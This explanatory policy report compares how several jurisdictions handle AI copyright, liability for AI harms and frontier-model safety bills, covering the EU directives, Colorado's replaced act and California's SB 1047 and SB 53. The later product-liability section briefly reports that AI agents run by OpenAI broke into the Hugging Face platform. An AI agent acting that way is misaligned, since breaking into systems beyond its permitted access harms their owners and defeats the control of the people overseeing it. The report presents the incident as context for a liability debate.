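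The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had asked for such a date in its report that March. It wanted a final decision within a year and, in the meantime, a clear statement that there would be no exception with an opt-out, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report*. The committee argued that the long consultation and ministers' mixed messages had undermined trust and stalled licensing and investment. Its complaint implies that delay hurt rights holders even though they preferred the existing law, because a developer has less reason to buy a licence if Parliament might soon make it unnecessary. The Society of Authors had said much the same during the consultation.

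### What slipped next

The government replied to the committee on 15 May 2026 that it had no current plans to amend copyright law, according to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*. It had, however, promised to review the tools creators use to control their work online, set up a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, and consult that summer on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance.

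Disclosure, the issue over which the Lords had rebelled, became part of the review of creators' tools. Phelan's parliamentary petition, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a legal duty on developers to disclose the works they train on. It gathered more than 10,000 signatures, enough to require a government response. On 27 August 2026, fifteen months after peers had voted for such a duty, ministers did not reject it but said they were still considering what information would be useful and what developers could reasonably provide.

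The consultation on digital replicas was due in the summer but had not begun by October. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee covering culture and media, wrote to the creative industries minister (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She first asked which minister was responsible for AI and copyright, because a reorganisation of departments had left this unclear. She also asked when the consultation would begin, when the review of creators' tools would appear and whether an interim report on labelling was still due that autumn. She requested answers by 30 October.

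Deadlock is a poor explanation for the missed consultation on digital replicas. Slaughter and May's *UK Government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* identifies replicas as an area where the government and the Lords committee broadly agreed. A reorganisation is a likelier cause, and it may have slowed the contested work too. Nobody outside government can easily tell how much of the silence on copyright is due to a dispute between industries and how much is due to the reorganisation.

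### Australia, Europe and the United States

In October 2025 Rowland ruled out a text and data mining exception, which appeared to settle in Australia the question that Britain had left open. The Australian government turned to other questions, including whether to create a paid collective licence, under which one body would license many owners' works and share out the fees. By October 2026 the leaked proposals had brought an exception back into consideration. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) likens the leaked opt-out plan to the one that Britain dropped after Paul McCartney and Elton John campaigned against it. The two governments had moved in opposite directions, although each faced much the same pair of industries. Developers lose nothing by asking again, so a government that has refused an exception can still come under pressure to allow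 one.

The EU already has the compromise that Britain abandoned, and the debate there is now about how well it works. Owners who want to keep their online works out of AI training must opt out in machine-readable form. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted by a large majority for a resolution calling for fuller disclosure of training data, payment for creators, and the application of EU copyright rules to any generative model sold in the EU, wherever its developer trained it. The resolution does not bind the Commission, which would have to propose any new law, so the existing opt-out remains in force.

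US senators have introduced bills on both consent and disclosure. One, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal in July 2025, would let copyright owners sue companies that train on their work without consent. Another, from Democrat Peter Welch, would let them use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had used their work. Neither had passed either chamber by the spring of 2026. That March the White House advised Congress to leave the fair use question to the courts, but said it believed training was lawful. This advice fits Graber's account of politicians who use judges to avoid choosing between their supporters, except that the administration openly stated which outcome it favoured.

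In California, AB 412, a bill by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would make developers of generative AI document the copyrighted works they knowingly trained on and give owners a way to ask whether theirs were among them. The Assembly passed it in 2025, but Bauer-Kahan then postponed the Senate's decision to 2026. Like Kidron's proposal, the bill did not address whether developers need permission to use the works, but it still met resistance.

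The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that large companies could afford to comply with AB 412 but startups could not. This concern has some merit because, as the British impact assessment also noted, no single register links the billions of files on the web to their owners, so a small developer could not look them up. But lawmakers could ease the burden on startups by limiting the disclosure duty to large developers or to registered works. Opponents also pointed out that copyright is a federal matter. A state cannot create its own copyright, and a state disclosure duty based on federal copyrights invites a lawsuit over whether it exceeds the state's authority.

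### The default on paper and in fact

The existing law stayed in force throughout these disputes, but its practical effect depends heavily on where a developer makes its copies. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying takes place normally applies.

| Place | The law on paper | What happens in practice |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Commercial training on protected works usually needs a licence | Large developers train abroad, while smaller firms adapting models in Britain face the restriction |
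| Australia | There is no mining exception, so commercial copying usually needs a licence | Developers can train abroad, and owners negotiate without knowing whether an exception is coming |
| European Union | Developers may copy works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out | Owners must do the work of refusing, and courts are still deciding what counts as a valid refusal |
| United States | Fair use depends on the facts of each case | Many developers train without licences and defend the practice in court |
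| California | Federal copyright law applies, and a state law requires a general summary of training data | An owner can seldom tell from a summary whether a developer used a particular work |

By March 2026, the UK Government had counted more than 70 American copyright cases involving AI. Until the courts settle them, developers in the United States face legal risk, but no rule stops them from training. Britain's rule is strict on paper but binds mainly those who have to work there. A startup that adapts an existing model using specialist medical papers, for example, may lack the money or legal advice to move that work overseas. Ministers acknowledged that large developers could take advantage of foreign law more easily than small ones.

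British copyright owners have little recourse when AI developers copy their work abroad. The High Court has held that a model trained overseas could count as an infringing copy when someone imports it, but only if the model contains a copy of the work. Owners who cannot show that it does must rely on the law of the country where the training took place. The ruling was under appeal when ministers published their report.

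A government could instead attach its copyright rules to the sale of a model, as the European Parliament proposed and many British publishers wanted. A developer would then have to comply with the rules of each market it sold into, and would gain nothing from training elsewhere. But the developer could refuse to sell in a country with such rules, and British ministers judged that risk too great, since many British startups build on foreign models. The EU's market is larger, so a developer would lose more by leaving it. If the EU adopted such a rule and developers stayed, Britain and Australia would find it much easier to follow.

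## Withdrawn and rewritten liability rules

Britain's preferred copyright rule never reached a vote. Governments got further with rules on liability for harm before reversing course. The EU had a formal proposal for more than two years but withdrew it before Parliament or the member states had voted on it. Colorado passed a law and set its start date, then replaced the law before it took effect.

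### Two ways to make a claim easier to prove

In most of Europe, a person harmed by a company they have no contract with must usually prove that the company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. Both are difficult when nobody can easily see how an AI system reached its result and the company holds the evidence. The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (28 September 2022) would have left national rules on fault in place but made fault and causation easier to prove.

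One device was court-ordered disclosure, limited to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. A person who suspected such a system of causing harm would have had to ask the company for evidence first. If the company refused, the person could go to court, even before suing, with enough facts to make a claim plausible. The judge could order the company to hand over what was necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If a company being sued ignored the order, the court would presume that it had broken the duty the evidence concerned, unless the company proved otherwise.

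The other device was a presumption that the company's fault had led to what the system did. A court would apply it when three things were true:

- The company had broken a duty meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system's output.
- The victim had proved that the output caused the harm.

If an operator let an AI system run outside its permitted area and it did damage there, the court could presume a causal link. The court could not do so if the operator had merely failed to register the system, because registration would not have changed what the system did. The company could rebut any such presumption.

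In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for operators of high-risk AI. The Commission worried that heavier liability would slow innovation, so it proposed only the two rules on proof. It left the most contested question, whether to impose strict liability, to a review planned for five years after the rules took effect. That review would also consider compulsory insurance.

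### A rejected applicant, with and without the directive

Suppose Marta, an accountant, applies for a job. The employer's recruitment software scores each application out of 100 and rejects any below 60. Marta's gets 41 because she studied at a small college that hardly appears in the software maker's training data. A person reading her application would have invited her to an interview.

Without the directive, Marta must prove that the maker or the employer broke a legal duty, that the breach lowered her score, that she lost the job because of the low score, and that national law compensates such a loss. She doesn't know her score or the training data, and whether she can get them depends on the country and the judge. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) gives the example of a 2014 ruling in which Germany's highest civil court let a credit-scoring company keep its formula secret.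 The AI Act gives her a right to an explanation and lets her complain to a regulator, but it doesn't provide compensation.

Under the directive, she would first ask for the records. If refused, she could show a judge that she met every requirement in the advertisement and that the rejection arrived within minutes. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) used recruitment services as an example of where victims would get access to evidence. If the records showed that the training data failed the AI Act's quality standards, the court could presume that the bad data had lowered her score. The maker could rebut this, for example by showing that she would have scored 41 anyway because she lacked a required licence.

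She could still have lost, because she would have had to prove that she would have got the job or, in some countries, at least that she lost a real chance of it. The disclosure rule could also have worked against her, because for high-risk systems the presumption did not apply if the company showed that she had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. And if a recruiter had looked at the 41 and then rejected her, the company could have pointed to the proposal's exclusion of harm "caused by a human assessment". According to Verfassungsblog, courts could have narrowed that exclusion by following an EU ruling on credit scores, but she would have had to litigate the point.

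Member states would also have had two years to write the directive into national law, and it would have applied only to harm after that. Even if the EU had adopted it in 2025, it would probably not have helped anyone rejected before 2027.

### Why the Commission gave up

Parliament and the member states set the proposal aside until they had finished the AI Act. The Commission sent an updated text in July 2024, according to the European Parliament's legislative timeline, *AI liability directive*. That September, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI and eventually turning it into a law on all software. The committee held a hearing on 30 January 2025. On 11 February, the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement".

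Parliament was split within parties as well as between them. Axel Voss, the German conservative leading its work on the directive, accused the Commission of a "Wild West approach" that benefited only Big Tech, according to Wiggin's *EU AI Liability Directive*. He planned to continue and hold a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026. The internal market committee also voted at first to keep working on liability, but in May 2025 it called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. Among member states, Poland wanted to continue during its presidency of the Council in the first half of 2025. Kroet reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that some governments and MEPs resisted the withdrawal. The Commission nevertheless confirmed it in July and published the notice on 6 October.

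Companies stood to both gain and lose from the directive. In a 2020 survey that the Commission cited, 43% of firms planning to adopt AI named liability as an external obstacle, the most common answer. Officials argued that common rules would spare firms from dealing with 27 national systems, and estimated that this would add €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. But the directive harmonised only rules on proof, so a company would still have needed lawyers who knew each country's law on fault and damages, as Verfassungsblog points out. Businesses would have faced more successful claims and gained little certainty, so few had much reason to defend the proposal.

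The people who stood to gain most from the directive were those who might one day be harmed by an AI system, and most of them did not yet know it. Consumer and civil rights groups represented them and wrote to the Commission to object to its withdrawal, but no large industry had a comparable stake in keeping the directive. In the copyright dispute, by contrast, publishers and AI developers could both mobilise.

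Three explanations for the withdrawal have circulated:

US Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI rules at a summit in Paris, where he also met Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, just before the Commission announced the withdrawal. The timing suggests that American pressure played a part, but it is weak evidence. The Commission usually prepares its annual programme over weeks, although it could have added one item late, and the directive was in trouble before Vance spoke. The Commission's documents on the decision would be much better evidence. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat MEP, asked for them and sued when he did not get them.

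By the end of 2024 the EU had adopted the AI Act and a revised directive on defective products. Opponents of a third law argued that these two made it unnecessary. That is partly true for injuries and damaged property, but not for cases like Marta's.

The Commission's forecast that legislators would not agree is plausible, but they had hardly begun to negotiate. Member states had held only preliminary talks at working level, and Voss had not yet published a draft. Support in Parliament alone was evidently not enough to save a proposal. The Commission also withdrew a regulation on patents in the same programme, citing the same lack of agreement, although Parliament had adopted its position on that one in February 2024.

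The patents case suggests that the Commission was looking for proposals to drop. It had made simplifying EU law a priority, and a stalled proposal with few business supporters was easy to give up. The Commission cited overlap as its reason, and American criticism may have affected the timing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also argued that member states would have applied the directive "in different ways". That is a reason to propose a regulation, which applies directly in every country, rather than to leave 27 sets of national rules that differ even more.

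The pause also helped defeat the directive. Legislators had delayed work on it to finish the AI Act, and opponents then cited the finished act as a reason not to resume. Under the directive, a claimant like Marta would have had to show that a software maker had broken the act's high-risk duties, which the EU has since postponed.

### What product liability covers instead

The revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it was not at fault. Courts can also order manufacturers to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. For the harm it covers, then, victims get stronger protection than the withdrawn directive offered. But it covers only some kinds:

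| What happens | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI medical app recommends the wrong dose and a patient is injured | Yes | Personal injury |
| A faulty update wipes a family's photos | Yes | Loss of private data |
| An AI agent loses its owner's savings in bad trades | No | Purely financial loss |
| A control system ruins machinery in a factory | No | Property in commercial use |
| Recruitment software wrongly rejects Marta | No | No injury, property damage or lost data |

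A company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates this gap with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Courts will have to decide whether this defence protects the makers of AI models whose behaviour even experts struggle to predict.

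Five days before the deadline for putting the directive into national law, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). An EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so Austrian victims may have to rely on the older law until parliament acts.

Calls for a new liability law returned in October 2026, after AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. In a debate in Parliament, Socialists and Greens called for AI companies to be liable in the same way as other manufacturers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wanted a law that also covered testing and development. That would fill a gap, because product liability covers only products that have been put on the market or into service, and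 a model can do damage during testing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish MEP from Voss's political group, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

Virkkunen made a similar argument at a summit in Dublin that month, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). If the AI Act is enough, the Commission has no reason to propose the new version it said it would consider, so it is moving from deferral towards refusal.

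### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 was meant to prevent harms like Marta's. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but complained of its "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to amend it. They failed to do so in the regular session of 2025. In the August special session, several competing bills also failed before legislators settled for delaying the law's start to June 2026.

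The working group Polis appointed that October published a replacement in March 2026. On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the original act. It argued that the disclosure duties violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak, and that the discrimination rules violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* recounts that the Justice Department joined on xAI's side on 24 April. The department argued that the act would push companies into treating people differently by race and sex. It was acting on a December 2025 presidential order to challenge state AI laws.

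Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then agreed not to enforce the act, or any replacement passed that session, until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request to suspend it. A judge approved the agreement on 27 April without deciding whether the act was constitutional. Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May and passed it on 12 May. Polis signed it two days later.

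Both laws deal with decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education and public services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) differs from the original act as follows:

| Subject | Original act (2024) | Replacement (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a decision or is a "substantial factor" in it | Automated tools that "materially influence" a decision, with exceptions for advertising, routine tasks and others |
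| Discrimination | Developers and users must take reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Impact assessments | Users must carry them out every year | None |
| Risk management | Users must run a programme | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Companies must report known or foreseeable discrimination | None |
| Developers' documentation | Uses, training data and limits, plus testing methods and steps against discrimination | Uses, training data and limits |
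| Notice before a decision | Detailed notice | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a refusal | Main reasons, the AI's contribution and data sources | Within 30 days, a plain account of the decision and the tool's role; more on request |
| Correcting data | Available generally | Available after an unfavourable decision |
| Human review | A right to appeal | Review by a trained person with power to change the decision, where "commercially reasonable" |
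| Lawsuits over discrimination | Developer and user can each owe the full damages | Each pays according to its share of the fault |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem until 2030 |
| Start | February, then June 2026 | January 2027 |

The new rule on fault settles a conflict between businesses, such as a developer of recruitment software and an employer who buys it, who each benefit when the other pays for discrimination. Under the new rule, a developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to, and neither company can use a contract to pass on liability for its own part in discrimination.

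If Marta had applied in Denver, the original act would have made the employer check the software for discrimination each year, before she saw the advertisement. The replacement lets her learn that software played a part, correct mistakes in her data and usually ask for a person to review the decision. Neither law gives her a new right to sue. She can use the state's existing discrimination law, but without the employer's impact assessments, which her lawyers could have demanded as evidence under the original act. Colorado, like the EU, dropped the part of its plan that would have produced evidence for victims.

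### Improving the law or dismantling it

The best case for the delay is that the original act, with its vague duty of "reasonable care", was unlikely to work. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, a law firm's analysis, supports replacing assessments that firms write mainly to protect themselves with clear duties. The replacement is more specific about human review, requiring the reviewer to consider the original evidence and not simply accept the software's result. It attracted broad support from both parties, and even some consumer advocates had criticised the original. Though less strict, it may be easier to defend in court because it drops many of the provisions that xAI attacked.

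PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the revision moves the focus from the technology to its real-world results. This is true of the rights that follow a refusal, but the revision also removed the only duty aimed directly at preventing discrimination, which is itself a real-world result.

The case for calling the rewrite a dismantling begins with that removal. Notices go to one person at a time, while discrimination often shows up only across many people. Suppose a tool rejects 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 equally qualified men. Each rejected woman could receive an accurate notice with correct data and still not see the difference, but an employer looking at all 200 results could. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from EPIC, a privacy group that had supported strong state rules, lists the lost assessments, risk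 programmes and reports, and criticises the many exemptions. It also notes that Polis had backed a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, so the governor who appointed the working group was not neutral about whether states should have such laws.

Enforcement also looks thin. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would take 40% of one employee's time. EPIC's complaint that individuals cannot sue is weaker evidence that the act was dismantled, because the original did not let them sue either.

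More than 50 civil society groups warned in August 2025 that further delay would reward "intransigence" by businesses in the negotiations, according to Government Technology's *Colorado Passes Bill Amending Current AI Legislation*. Later events largely support that warning. The main changes followed objections that businesses and the governor had raised since 2024, not new evidence such as trial assessments that found nothing useful. Nobody could learn from how the original law worked because it never applied. The delay did produce better rules on notice and review, but legislators could have added these without removing the duties to look for discrimination.

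Shook, Hardy & Bacon expects that many firms had already adopted procedures for the June date and must now decide whether to keep them. If the act had applied from February, more companies would have paid for assessments, and some might have wanted to keep the rules so that competitors could not avoid the cost. The employers in Hacker's benefits case came to defend their exemption in much the same way. But an earlier start might also have brought xAI's lawsuit sooner, and a judge might then have suspended the act.

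Businesses asked for more time under the narrower law too. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, proposed that the duties begin at least twelve months after the state publishes its final rules. Weiser's office kept the January date but offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The Chamber fairly objected that this promise does not bind the office, though a company that breaks the rules by mistake still usually has 60 days to fix the problem.

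The court agreement may delay enforcement anyway. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended that month. Law firms disagree about when xAI had to file its request. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* put the deadline at 11 June 2026, while McDermott tied it to the final adoption of the state's rules. If McDermott is right, the law could take effect on 1 January 2027 and remain unenforced for months.

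The rules will also determine how many job applicants the law reaches. The August 2026 draft offered two tests for whether a tool is covered, and the choice between them will determine whether the law applies to some of the most common recruiting software, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. At the hearing on 26 October, EPIC pressed for stronger rules, while the Chamber wanted a narrower presumption about which tools influence a decision.

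## Frontier model bills in California and Congress

Colorado's law concerned harm to individuals, such as a rejected job applicant, while bills on frontier models address rarer and much larger harms, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. California's legislature passed such a bill in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He signed a weaker one a year later, and New York followed. Congress has passed none, although some members have repeatedly tried to stop states from passing their own.

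### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that further trained someone else's model counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

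The cost test would have narrowed the law's coverage over time. A training run of 2 × 10^26 operations that cost $150 million in 2024 would cost $75 million once computing prices had halved, so the law would no longer have covered a new model of that size. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the $100 million cost threshold would have changed only with inflation.

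Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and adopt a written safety protocol that set out how it would test for "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered equally grave harm from a model acting with little supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

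Under SB 1047, developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, they also had to hire an independent auditor every year. They had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a summary in a database of AI laws. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

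The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control. Meta, which let anyone download some of its models, would not have had to switch off copies on other people's machines. But it would have had to test in advance for what others might do by modifying its models, and that worried supporters of open models.

The state attorney general would have enforced these requirements. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and 30% for a later violation, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024). For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

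### Concessions to developers, and a veto

Wiener had made major concessions by then. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the March 2024 version set up a state body to oversee frontier development. By August legislators had replaced it with a board whose main job was to approve another agency's regulations. They had also removed the threat of prosecution for perjury from developers' safety statements and replaced a demand for "reasonable assurance" against critical harm with a duty of "reasonable care". Under the new wording, a developer that tested thoroughly but missed a flaw could cite its tests in its defense, whereas the flaw would have counted heavily against it under the old wording.

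The most important concession limited penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent threat. Earlier versions of the bill had let the attorney general seek penalties for poor safety practices before anything went wrong. Under the final bill, a judge could still order a developer to comply, but much of the bill's preventive force depended on developers' fear of having to pay after a disaster.

Anthropic, which had asked for most of these changes, then said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that parts remained "concerning or ambiguous to us" (West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill*, 2024). OpenAI stayed opposed (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024), as did Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Anthropic sold similar products and would have faced similar compliance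 costs, so those costs alone cannot explain why they disagreed.

Elon Musk, who owned an AI developer, supported the bill, while Nancy Pelosi, a San Francisco Democrat and former Speaker of the House, criticised it. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports both positions and the Assembly's vote of 49 to 15 in favour. SAG-AFTRA, the union of film and television performers, urged Newsom to sign the bill, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, several of which were lobbying against it. Investors argued that the bill would burden startups. Wiener answered that the $100 million and $10 million thresholds exempted most of them.

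Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected on 29 September that the bill regulated models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence of how capabilities were developing. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and promised to work on legislation.

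The blogger thezvi wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill's safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. This understates the audits and the ban on risky releases, which went further than anything developers had to do at the time. But it is a fair description of the safety policy requirement, because the bill left each company to design its own tests.

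### What came back in SB 53, and in New York

Newsom asked a group of academics to analyse the risks of frontier models. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher who had publicly opposed SB 1047. In a June 2025 report, the group supported transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. Wiener wrote much of this into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

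New York similarly scaled back its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act between the bill's passage in June 2025 and its signing that December. Alex Bores, a state Assembly member and former software engineer, was one of its two sponsors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE as passed | RAISE as signed and amended |
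|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with yearly revenue over $500 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Release of risky models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
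| Safety plan | Written, published with redactions, and followed | Published and followed | Written, published with redactions, and followed | Published and followed |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
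| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 undermines Newsom's main argument for vetoing SB 1047, because it too covers only the largest models, misses small, specialised ones that are dangerous, and takes no more account of where people use a model. Its revenue test makes it narrower in one respect, since a young company with an enormous model and few customers avoids the main duties. If size thresholds had been his real objection, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's audits, shutdown duty and release ban, which is consistent with his objecting mainly to the burden on developers. His call for evidence was sincere enough that he commissioned a report and signed a law that drew on it, but the report supported outside evaluation and the law left it out. Shortly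 before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final vote. Meta called the signed law a positive step. OpenAI, which had pressed California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of the state's own rules, welcomed the part of the law that moved in that direction. Andreessen Horowitz kept arguing that state laws would burden startups.

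By 2025 the largest developers already published safety frameworks, so a duty to publish one required little extra work from them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest bills failed to advance, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The resulting laws can require little. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), which compares the state laws with the proposals in Congress, legal researcher Charlie Bullock points out that Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a brief, general framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

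Illinois revived one of the lost requirements, outside audits, in a law it passed in 2026. Bullock thinks the audit section is well drafted but expects it to weaken in practice. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, the law requires only "generally accepted" standards, and nobody has the express power to write more detailed ones. Auditors competing for a few rich clients then have a reason to be less demanding than their rivals.

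### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill. Senators reworked the ban into a condition on federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for children's safety and for performers' rights in their own voice and likeness. Blackburn then withdrew her support because she thought the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

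The vote count overstates the opposition to federal preemption, because supporters had nothing to gain by defending the ban once the compromise had collapsed. But the episode shows how many groups could object, including governors of both parties, children's advocates and Nashville's music business. The ban would have removed state laws without giving these groups federal protection in return.

Republican leaders tried again that winter to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill. They gave up in December, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the idea controversial and said "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The same article cites a Forbes estimate of $150 million for the lobbying fight over these laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that has received money from donors concerned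 about AI safety, was prominent on the states' side.

Republicans were also divided over scope. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) that even colleagues who wanted some preemption could not agree on "the level". Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri told the same outlet that Congress needed to legislate on AI itself.

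### The House draft of June 2026

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 ban and spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a new preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed officials that April. In their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, Obernolte accepted federal duties on developers, and Trahan accepted a three-year override of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

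The safety duties fall mainly on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They would have to publish a framework explaining how they judge and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call. The bill would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, $100 million a year and the power to license auditors, making it something close to a regulator. Bullock considers this the draft's great advantage over the Illinois law, because the licensing rules could cover conflicts of interest and set minimum standards for an audit.

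The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have auditors judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate, but its definition of adequacy is permissive. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. If an auditor expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and puts the chance of a $500 billion disaster at 5%, the expected loss is $25 billion, so on a plain reading the model passes. Auditors could weigh disasters more heavily, but the definition does not require it. Bullock adds that it is unclear what would happen to a developer that hired an auditor and then ignored the findings.

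The override drew the most criticism. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current minimum for state laws into a federal maximum, and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. The sponsors exempted laws on the use of AI, so a state could still control how schools use chatbots. But the draft defines development to include deciding before release whether a model is safe enough. It might therefore override a future state law that required developers to test chatbots for encouraging self-harm before selling them, with no federal rule to replace it.

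Bullock calls the federal framework the best yet proposed but says the bill is harmful as written. He would accept the framework if it displaced only the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, and he thinks most safety advocates would too. He doubts that a court would read the draft that narrowly.

Trahan's own office said the override would also cover California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. That gives copyright owners a stake in a dispute about catastrophic risk, because they would lose one of their few sources of information on what developers copied.

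Developers were more comfortable with the general bargain. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the state frontier laws into federal law and then preempt the states. By then the company could accept those laws because they required little that it was not already doing, and a single national version would spare it from having to follow fifty state versions.

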